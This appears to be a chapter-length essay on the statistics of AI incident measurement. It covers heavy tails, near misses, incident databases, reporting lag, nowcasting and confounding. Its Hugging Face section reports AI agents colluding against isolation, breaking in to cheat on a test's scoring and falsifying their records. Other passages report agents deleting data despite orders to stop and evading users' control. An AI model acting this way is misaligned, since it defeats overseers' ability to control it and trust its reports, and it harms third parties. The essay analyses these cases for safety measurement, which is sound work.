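Even a perfect count of deaths can mislead when a few very large accidents account for most of them. Statisticians call losses of this kind heavy-tailed. Suppose an industry has accidents of three sizes:

| Deaths in one accident | Frequency | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times a year | 10 |
| 100 | once in 10 years | 10 |
| 10,000 | once in 200 years | 50 |

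The long-run average is 70 deaths a year, but a 20-year record has a 90% chance of containing none of the largest accidents. Such a record typically gives an average of 20 deaths a year, less than a third of the true figure. Most of the remaining records contain one of the largest accidents and give an average of about 520, more than seven times the true figure. The errors cancel out across all possible records, but nine out of ten people who rely on their own record will underestimate the average.

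They may also overrate their safety measures. A measure that prevented every accident with a single death, and no others, would halve the deaths in the typical 20-year record but reduce the long-run average by only a seventh, from 70 to 60.

These numbers are invented, but the record at Texas City was somewhat similar. According to the CSB, 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, or about one every 16 months. The explosion killed as many people in one day as would have died in almost 20 years at that rate. AI misuse could be even more extreme if it includes many small frauds and, very occasionally, an attack that kills thousands.

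### Near misses

The releases from the stack at Texas City were near misses, and some were presumably much nearer than others. Heinrich's ratio treats them all alike. Nuclear engineers instead estimate how close each event came to disaster, a method called accident precursor analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used it since 1979. When a pump fails or a plant loses outside power, analysts take what went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of the accident rate:

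estimated accidents per reactor-year = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/T

Each p is the probability that one event would lead to core damage, and T is the number of reactor-years observed. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years without an accident include 40 events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, and two that each had a 1 in 100 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.024, so the estimated rate is one accident in about 42,000 reactor-years. From the absence of accidents alone, we could only conclude that the rate was probably below one in 333 reactor-years. The two worst events contribute 83% of the estimated risk.

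In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had no core accidents on its record, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

The method depends on the risk model that supplies the probabilities. Nuclear engineers know the plant's design and have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but if they overlook a way a disaster could happen, they will underestimate the danger of some near misses. AI developers have much less information. The eleven months in which Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological-weapons filters resemble what a nuclear analyst would call a degraded condition, a period in which a safeguard was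 missing. To estimate how close that came to disaster, someone would need to know how likely it was that a user wanted to build a weapon and how likely such a user was to succeed with the AI model's help, and nobody has good figures for either.

People also tend to draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager almost as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone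 had the same information about the chance of damage.

A near miss contains bad news and some good news: something went wrong, and no disaster followed. The bad news is usually much stronger evidence. Suppose near misses are ten times as common in a badly maintained plant as in a sound one, and end in disaster 10% of the time in the bad plant and 1% of the time in the sound one. A near miss that ends harmlessly then multiplies the odds that the plant is badly maintained by

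10 × 0.90/0.99 = 9.1

The harmless ending is weak evidence, since it reduces the factor only from 10 to 9.1. Anyone who treats the event as a success because of it is ignoring the stronger evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A failure can reveal more than a near miss if somebody investigates it thoroughly. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. The break-in alone proved that such an attack was possible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

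*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how and why it happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

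OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who investigated the attack, recalls expecting to find a few agents that wanted to steal the answers and had either escaped separately or been set up by OpenAI to work together. Cotra was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

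One agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, so an evaluator who designs a test assuming that 1,200 agents are isolated may mistake them for 1,200 independent trials. Falsified records are also a problem because investigators and automated monitors may rely on them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Those they noticed were small and obvious, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

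The investigation did not produce a rate for such attacks. More than 90% of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began joined it, but that is not the probability that such an agent will attack another company, because the agents had access to the same messages and many had been given tasks they could not complete legitimately. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many comparable tests OpenAI had run and how many led to something similar. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Even a reliable rate might not apply to released products, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype not intended for release.

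Cotra nevertheless writes that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating by single agents that was publicly known six months earlier. The comparison is good evidence that agents can now cooperate in ways not publicly seen before. It is weaker evidence of how fast the danger is growing, because it compares the worst known cases from two periods. When events are heavy-tailed, the worst case can become far worse from one period to the next without any change in the underlying risk. AI capabilities improved over those six months, so a real increase in risk is plausible, but the incident alone can't show how large it was.

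The investigation also helps to identify a smaller event worth counting, which is unauthorised contact between agents that should be isolated. The attack grew out of such contact, which OpenAI has said had been occurring in training since May. A developer that recorded every such contact, and the number of runs in which it could have happened, could calculate a rate for an event that is much more common than a break-in and shares a cause with this attack.

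## Reporting: which incidents get counted, and against what

People outside AI companies can't count unauthorised contacts between agents, or the runs in which they could have happened. They mostly rely on public databases of incidents, which have grown quickly. The number of incidents in such a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × probability of being reported

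A count can therefore double while the true rate halves, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that somebody reports | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 |

If the developer had introduced a safety measure between the two years, anyone who saw only the last row would probably conclude that the measure had failed.

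Reports of chatbots responding badly to users at risk of self-harm also rose, while the share of such conversations that went badly may have fallen. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched two databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in one database and from 8 to 77 in the other. The paper also used usage figures to estimate that US conversations in which people sought support with such thoughts tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while bad responses rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

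That estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and because the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's own grading of the models it released in August and October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues give a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

### How cases reach the databases

Contributors send the AI Incident Database reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which to include. By about May 2026, 123 named people had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into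 incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half of all cases got through each of these six steps, the database would contain 1.6% of them. If 60% got through each step, it would contain 4.7%, about three times as many.

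Incidents are most likely to be counted when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, and when the victims speak English and can publicise what happened. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English might never appear in the data, even if it harmed thousands of people.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but rarely do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), AI Incident Database founder McGregor blames legal liability, because a company's honest written account of what went wrong could become evidence against it in court.

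News coverage also distorts the cases it reports. A review of 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots found that they leaned towards severe outcomes and often blamed the AI on limited evidence. A database built from such articles can therefore miss most harms and include some that AI did not cause.

The OECD's monitor can count the same harm several times because it groups articles only within a four-day window. A lawsuit filed months after a death may become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the 77 matches for 2025, three individual cases remained.

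### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it was a year ago. Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. The next three quarterly roundups listed 108, 109 and 148, the last covering May to July 2026. By mid-November, the latest ID on the database's home page was 1828, which was 210 higher than three and a half months earlier.

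Atherton, who helps edit the database, warns against treating clusters of new entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched for older cases that the international media had missed. Kosovo may have no more AI incidents per person than its neighbours.

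Each entry also adds one to the total, regardless of how much harm was done. Incident 1824 was a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 involved a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

The OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, 35% more than the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues found around May. More than a third of the earlier total were hazards. Because the count includes warnings, it can rise simply because people are more worried. The entries for 2 December, for example, include a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity and a talk by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes.

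The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for the growing coverage of AI, but it isn't a rate of harm, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) more cautiously presents its results as shifts in media coverage among 14 themes.

Sudden jumps in reported incidents are just as hard to interpret. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes the Loss of Control Observatory, a UK government-backed project that looks for AI systems evading their users' control. The project recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. It relies on people's posts on X about their experiences, and most of this year's cases came from software developers. The break-in at Hugging Face became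 public the same month, so users may have watched their agents more closely or posted more readily. The agents may also have behaved worse, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate without a measure of how much the AI systems were used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers whether a hospital should count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient encounter in which AI is active. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would give very different rates depending on which is counted.

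The right denominator for an AI assistant's incident rate depends on how the harm happens. If a single answer can cause it, such as a wrong drug dose, the best denominator is the number of conversations on that subject. Dividing by all conversations can hide a problem. If total conversations double because programmers start using the assistant, the rate of self-harm incidents per conversation will halve, though users in distress are no safer. If the harm builds up over months, as emotional dependence does, person-months of use are a better denominator, because no single conversation needs to look dangerous.

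Agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, also make incident rates harder to interpret because their tasks are getting longer. Suppose agents perform a million tasks in each of two years, the average task grows from 10 actions to 100, and incidents rise from 100 to 300. The rate per task has tripled, but the rate per action has fallen by 70%. A customer who hands over whole tasks faces more risk, even though each action is less likely to cause an incident. For a specific failure such as deleting a company's database, the rate should be calculated using only runs in which the agent had permission to delete it.

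Developers hold most of these figures but publish few of them. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. Nobody has a complete usage record for models that people download and run on their own computers.

Hospitals, banks and the police, meanwhile, are usually the ones who learn of the harms, but they don't know how much people use each system. Agent failures are an exception, because developers can see many of them in their own logs. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. Atherton's roundup for May to July lists 11 incidents under agents and cybersecurity. The two figures use different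 definitions, and many of the companies' cases may be minor, but the gap suggests that little of this behaviour becomes public.

### Why more reports can mean better safety

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that, according to NASA, these reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend. Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of problems it captures.

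The reports are useful anyway, and a rise in them can be good news. McGregor argues that incident reporting systems work because people know the aim is to prevent a repeat, not to punish them. If an airline stops punishing crews who admit mistakes, it will probably receive more reports straight away, even though its flights are no more dangerous. It can then fix a confusing checklist or a badly marked runway before somebody dies. Fewer reports could mean flying has become safer, or that crews have become afraid to report mistakes.

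A regulator that ranked AI developers by their number of reported incidents would therefore reward those that looked least carefully.

### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They assigned each incident a type of harm and one main cause, and counted the results. They did not fit statistical models or test hypotheses.

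The title claims that AI systems pass safety benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score, and then turn out to be unsafe. Testing this would require knowing which system was involved in each incident and how it had scored. Jiao and colleagues recorded neither the company nor any benchmark score. Some of the systems, such as a robot that knocked over a child in a shopping centre, would never have been given the tests used for chatbots. The incident counts would look much the same if systems with high scores caused a tenth as much harm as those with low scores, so the counts are almost no evidence about whether benchmarks work.

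Jiao and colleagues attribute 779 incidents, or 59%, to the way people or organisations deployed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. Their main argument, based on these counts, is that testing models cannot by itself anticipate the most commonly documented causes of harm.

This may be true, but the categories can't establish it. When Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the study classed this as a deployment failure, but a test with a simulated 13-year-old could have found the same problem. The coders also worked from public reports, which often lack technical details. Their agreement about causes was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the study calls the findings that depend on it provisional.

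The counts show which kinds of harm to children become public. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Jiao and colleagues caution that this does not mean they are more common than emotional dependence, which develops in private and rarely produces an event anyone could report.

Some individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals, because one case can be enough to show that a safety test misses a kind of harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a test of how an AI system treats its own users would have missed the harm to them.

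### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could raise the share of harms that reach a record. The main AI laws differ in whom they cover and what they count, as Sidhu and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues describe:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after a model is stolen or escapes control; some deception by a model that makes catastrophe more likely |
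| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | The same events as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents |

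California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems range from 2 to 15 days. Santoro expected the EU's reporting rules to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few reports about those systems are likely before those dates.

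California's rule won't produce a usable incident rate, because it covers only a handful of companies and events so severe that most years may have none. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, since nobody died or was injured. The rule can still alert the authorities to a disaster or a dangerous model, which is presumably its main purpose. New York's version has the same limits, and an earlier draft would have excluded almost every incident by setting the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

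The EU's rules are more likely to produce useful counts, because they cover individual deaths and serious injuries across many kinds of product. But companies report to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine the reports or publish them. The rules also leave out near misses, which are much more common. To calculate rates for some products, such as serious injuries per thousand uses of a diagnostic tool, regulators would also need comparable usage figures. They could collect these under a separate part of the AI Act, which requires companies to monitor their products after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

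A White House task force also told the AI industry on 10 October 2026 to immediately report agents that escape control or face consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and that the company took more than two months to tell the police. If companies comply, the number of known cases will probably jump even if agents behave no worse.

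### What incident databases are good for

McGregor started the AI Incident Database because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Developers can learn from a failure without knowing how often it happens. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta and continued despite commands to stop. These two cases are enough to suggest that developers shouldn't rely on instructions alone to prevent irreversible actions. They could also require a person's approval through a separate system that the agent can't override.

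Incident records can also show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of 487 disclosed events involving agents with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases. An attacker triggers the failure in every InjecAgent case, but the registry contains 92 failures that happened without an attacker, like the one at Replit. An agent could therefore score perfectly on InjecAgent and still have a serious weakness that the benchmark doesn't test.

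The same registry's totals would be misleading as rates. Actual harm occurred in 38% of its records, but this mostly reflects where the records came from. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks and failures in real use. If researchers published more demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall without agents becoming any safer.

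Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which can show whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a hidden one or lacked a tool it needed. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so people can learn less from a record without this detail. They recommend that developers and the companies using agents keep the logs and reasoning and give them to investigators on request.

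## Lag: evidence that arrives after the system has changed

Even a detailed and accurate incident report can come too late. Lag is the time between a system's use and the arrival of usable evidence of the harm it caused. It consists of four delays, each of which can outlast the version of the system that caused the harm.

### Four delays

Some harms take months of use to develop. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot contributed to the suicide of her teenage son, who started using it in April 2023 and died in February 2024. Mengesha and colleagues note that users in such cases had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Missed tumours also take time to show, so a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening had to follow women for two years.

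Somebody then has to notice that something went wrong. Anthropic discovered only in April 2026 that the biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms had been off since May 2025, so misuse in the first week could have gone unnoticed for eleven months.

People who know about a harm may not disclose it straight away. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the public learned of it on 24 October, when California suspended the company's permits.

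Agreeing on the cause can take longest. The mother in Florida sued in October 2024, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, US transport safety investigators took 20 months to publish their finding on the cause.

The total lag varies greatly between types of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between events and reports in the AI Incident Database. It averaged 170 days for driverless cars and 17 days for deepfakes since 2021. Half of those deepfakes surfaced within a day, probably because many deepfakes do their damage in public.

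A few very slow cases can dominate such an average. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the driverless-car delays implies that half the reports appear within about 17 days, but 18% take more than six months and 12% more than a year.

### Why the latest quarter looks safe

Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents every quarter. Half of all incidents surface within six months, half of the rest within the next six months, and so on. At the end of December, the year looks like this:

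| Quarter | Incidents that occurred | Incidents known so far |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 100 | 70 |
| April to June | 100 | 58 |
| July to September | 100 | 40 |
| October to December | 100 | 15 |

The known incidents fall by almost 80% over the year, although nothing has changed. A safety measure introduced in October would seem to have prevented more than half of incidents. A year later, the count for the fourth quarter will have risen from 15 to 79, but the most recent quarter will then look safest.

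Lag also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If 100 million conversations produce no reported harms, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 harms per 100 million. If all those conversations took place in the latest quarter, only about 15% of any harms would have surfaced, and the limit would be 19 per 100 million.

### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak, because many people are infected before a doctor diagnoses them. Their correction, called nowcasting, uses past delays to estimate how many events have already happened but haven't yet reached the data. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) compares this to the way insurers estimate claims that customers have yet to report. In its simplest form, the calculation is

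estimated incidents = incidents known so far / share expected to be known by now

For the latest quarter in the example, this gives 15/0.155, or about 97, close to the true figure of 100. But the estimate rests on only 15 incidents, so even if the analyst knew the delays exactly, the 95% interval would run from about 54 to 160. The correction removes the false improvement, but with an interval that wide, the analyst could easily miss a real one.

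Nowcasting requires the date of each past event and the date it entered the data. The analyst also has to estimate reporting delays from incidents old enough for the slow reports to have arrived. Last year's incidents make delays look too short because the slowest reports are still missing.

The delays must also stay stable, or the analyst must know how they are changing. Suppose a new law cuts the typical delay from six months to three. At the end of the quarter, 28 of the 100 incidents would be known instead of 15. An analyst still using the old delays would estimate 180 incidents and report an 80% rise in harm, when incidents were only being reported faster.

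At a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, proposed building nowcasting measures for AI. He presented work he co-authored with Abraham and colleagues, and concluded that nowcasting is possible but "super hard".

Abraham and colleagues found that 97.7% of recent deepfake incidents surfaced within four months, so they corrected incident counts for only the latest four months, by at most a factor of five. For driverless cars they corrected the latest six months, reasoning that 95% of reports arrive in that time. But according to their own fitted curve, 18% of reports take longer than six months. If the curve is right, the correction is too small. They leave accounting for delays that change over time to future work.

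They also compared the database with California's official records. Companies testing driverless cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for lag raised this to 0.20, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant correlation. The database never contained more than four incidents in a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions, and nowcasting can't recover incidents that nobody will ever report.

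### Versions that change faster than evidence arrives

OpenAI made four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every ten weeks. If the median incident took six months to surface, only about 12% of the incidents caused by a version used for ten weeks would be known when its successor arrived. Most of the evidence about the first GPT-5 deployment would then have appeared while people were using a later one.

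The delay between an incident and its report can make a new version of a system look either more dangerous or safer than it is. If a developer sorts incidents by report date, it will blame the new version for harms the old one caused. Sorting by event date will make the new version look too safe, because most of its incidents haven't been reported yet. The developer needs to know which version was involved in each incident and compare versions at the same age, for example by counting the incidents from each version that were reported within ten weeks of its release.

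A popular chatbot can have hundreds of millions of conversations in ten weeks, which is enough to measure many harms. But a harm that takes a year to develop won't appear in those ten weeks, however many people use the chatbot.

### Software that is "proven in use"

Engineers call software "proven in use" when they rely on its past operation as evidence that it is safe. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the conditions under which a clean record supports such a claim:

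- The software will receive the same inputs, with the same frequencies, as in the past.
- Its probability of failure stays constant.
- Earlier runs don't affect later ones, for instance because the software restarts from the same state each time.
- Somebody has detected and recorded every failure.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects how it behaves.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs be identical, not merely similar. For example, some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the past but occasionally occurs in a new setting, the software will fail there despite its clean record. They also describe a program that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had been sure it didn't depend on GPS.

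*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an imaginary example. A company has installed 100 temperature sensors running software version 1.4, and they have worked for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. It then sells the sensor, with new supporting chips, to a plant where extreme heat is routine. The chips produce more errors than before, the error log overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks. That is about 300 times the plant's limit of one failure in 100,000 hours.

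The old record didn't reveal this fault because the earlier plants shut down after extreme heat, which restarted the software before the log could fill up. The company fixes the fault in version 1.5, but it can't count the half a million hours toward the new version's record.

Leveson (2013) takes a stricter view in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, arguing that any change to the software, the hardware or the environment invalidates past experience unless engineers can prove, by non-statistical means, that the change is harmless. Her example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from the Ariane 4 but flew a steeper path. The software contributed to the rocket's explosion. Its earlier successful flights were no evidence of how it would behave on the new path.

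The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) also limits the argument by covering proven-in-use claims only for the two least demanding of its four safety levels.

Chatbots meet these conditions poorly even when the model stays the same. Users find new things to ask, and a newly published jailbreak can change the inputs overnight. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations. Because of lag, nobody can assume that every past failure is known, either.

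### Why airliners are different

The accident record of airliners implies that their critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures, far longer than any test before release could demonstrate. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes this reliability to decades of learning from experience. Engineers measured what they could, then investigated crashes and close calls to find what their tests had missed.

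Aviation's ability to learn from experience depended on designs that changed slowly. According to Downer, manufacturers delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies, so lessons from older aircraft still applied to newer ones. On this account, we know airliners are reliable from the long service record of similar designs. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that these practices are much harder for other industries to copy than people believe. They seem especially ill-suited to AI developers, who compete to adopt new methods quickly.

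Long records are less helpful for judging a new aircraft. In the email exchange with Jones, Strigini points out that regulators can see that most large airliners turned out to be safe, but when they certify a new type, they must decide whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. The Boeing 737 had been in service for about 50 years when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

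### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A new version of an AI system usually resembles the old one, so ignoring the old record completely would waste evidence. Researchers already pool the miles driven by driverless cars across software versions. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, and develops a conservative Bayesian method for doing the same with software.

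To carry evidence over, a developer would need to show that:

- the old version's record is long enough, and old enough for slow harms to have surfaced;
- people will use the new version in the same way, or the differences don't matter for the harm in question;
- the new version is no more likely to cause that harm, including when it works together with the existing safeguards.

Small doubts about each update can add up. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its first version keeps harm below an acceptable rate, and 90% sure at each update that the new version is no worse than the last. Without further evidence, it can count on only 85% confidence in the second version, 75% in the third and 65% in the fourth.

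An updated version has no record yet, so confidence that it is no worse than the old one has to come mostly from tests before release. Real outcomes from the old version are therefore useful evidence about the new one only if those tests would detect a change for the worse.

Testing the model alone may miss such a change. Suppose an old model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a year and a filter blocks 99% of them, so 10 reach users. The new model gives only 500, but the filter blocks just 95% of them because they are harder to recognise. The product is now more dangerous, with 25 dangerous answers reaching users a year, even though the model itself has improved.

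Releasing a system in stages can reduce reliance on tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company limits early use and asks only whether the system is likely to operate safely for the next short period. Each safe period then justifies more confidence about the next. This method suits driverless cars, whose crashes are discovered quickly. If a harm typically takes six months to surface, a ten-week stage would end before most of the evidence arrived.

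## Confounding: other reasons why harm rises or falls

Even if every harm came to light on the day it happened, a fall in harm after a developer introduces a safety measure would not show that the measure caused it. The effect of a measure is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it, among the same people over the same period:

effect = harm without the measure − harm with the measure

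Only one of these ever happens. If a developer switches on a filter in March, nobody can observe an April without the filter. Statisticians call that missing April the counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison uses February in its place, so it measures

observed fall = effect of the measure + fall that would have happened anyway

If harm would otherwise have risen, the last term is negative, and a measure that works can look useless or even dangerous.

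### Speed cameras and bad years

Local authorities tend to put speed cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Some of these places are dangerous and others have just had bad luck, which rarely lasts. Crashes there will probably fall with or without a camera, a pattern called regression to the mean.

Imagine a county with 1,000 junctions, each averaging two crashes a year. In any year, about 53 of them will have five or more crashes by chance, with about 286 crashes between them. The county installs cameras at these 53 junctions, but the cameras have no effect. The next year, the 53 junctions can expect about 105 crashes, a fall of 63%, even though the expected total for the county is still 2,000. Crashes at the other 947 junctions will rise by about 11%, because those junctions had been slightly lucky the year before. Using them as a comparison group would therefore make the cameras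 look even more effective.

Real junctions are not all equally dangerous, so a bad record is partly luck and partly a real warning. The usual way to separate the two is the empirical Bayes method, which the engineer Ezra Hauer helped to establish in road safety. It combines a site's own record with the average for similar sites, which a statistical model predicts from features such as road type and traffic:

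expected crashes = w × average for similar sites + (1 − w) × crashes at this site

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when true crash rates vary little among similar sites, because an unusual record is then more likely to be luck. If similar junctions average two crashes, this one had eight, and w is one half, the method predicts five crashes without a camera. If four occur after a camera is installed, crashes have halved from eight, but the camera's estimated effect is the drop from five to four, or 20%.

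Researchers at the University of Liverpool found almost exactly this gap in real data. According to *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008), accidents fell by 50% after cameras were in place, but by only 19% once the researchers allowed for regression to the mean. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) used the same method on 223 Norwegian cameras and found 22% fewer injury crashes nearby. So the cameras do seem to work, but much less well than the raw figures suggest. Fawcett and Thorpe point out in *Mobile safety cameras* that the correction makes the results look more precise than they are.

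Transport Scotland describes a better baseline, the period between the decision to install a camera and the day it starts working. Crashes in that period didn't affect the choice of site, so they are a fair sample of its usual risk. Transport Scotland adds that this baseline is rarely available in practice.

AI developers who add safeguards after a scandal have the same problem. If 20 equally safe chatbots each cause an average of four incidents a quarter, the one with the most incidents in a given quarter will typically have about eight. Suppose its developer adds a filter after bad press. The chatbot will probably have about four incidents the next quarter even if the filter does nothing.

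Hauer's method would be hard to use here, because it needs many similar sites with known traffic, and there are only a few large chatbots. But developers could often use Transport Scotland's baseline, because building and testing a filter takes time, and they can count failures in their logs during that time. This baseline may be too high if the scandal leads thousands of people to try to reproduce the failure.

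### Autopilot on motorways

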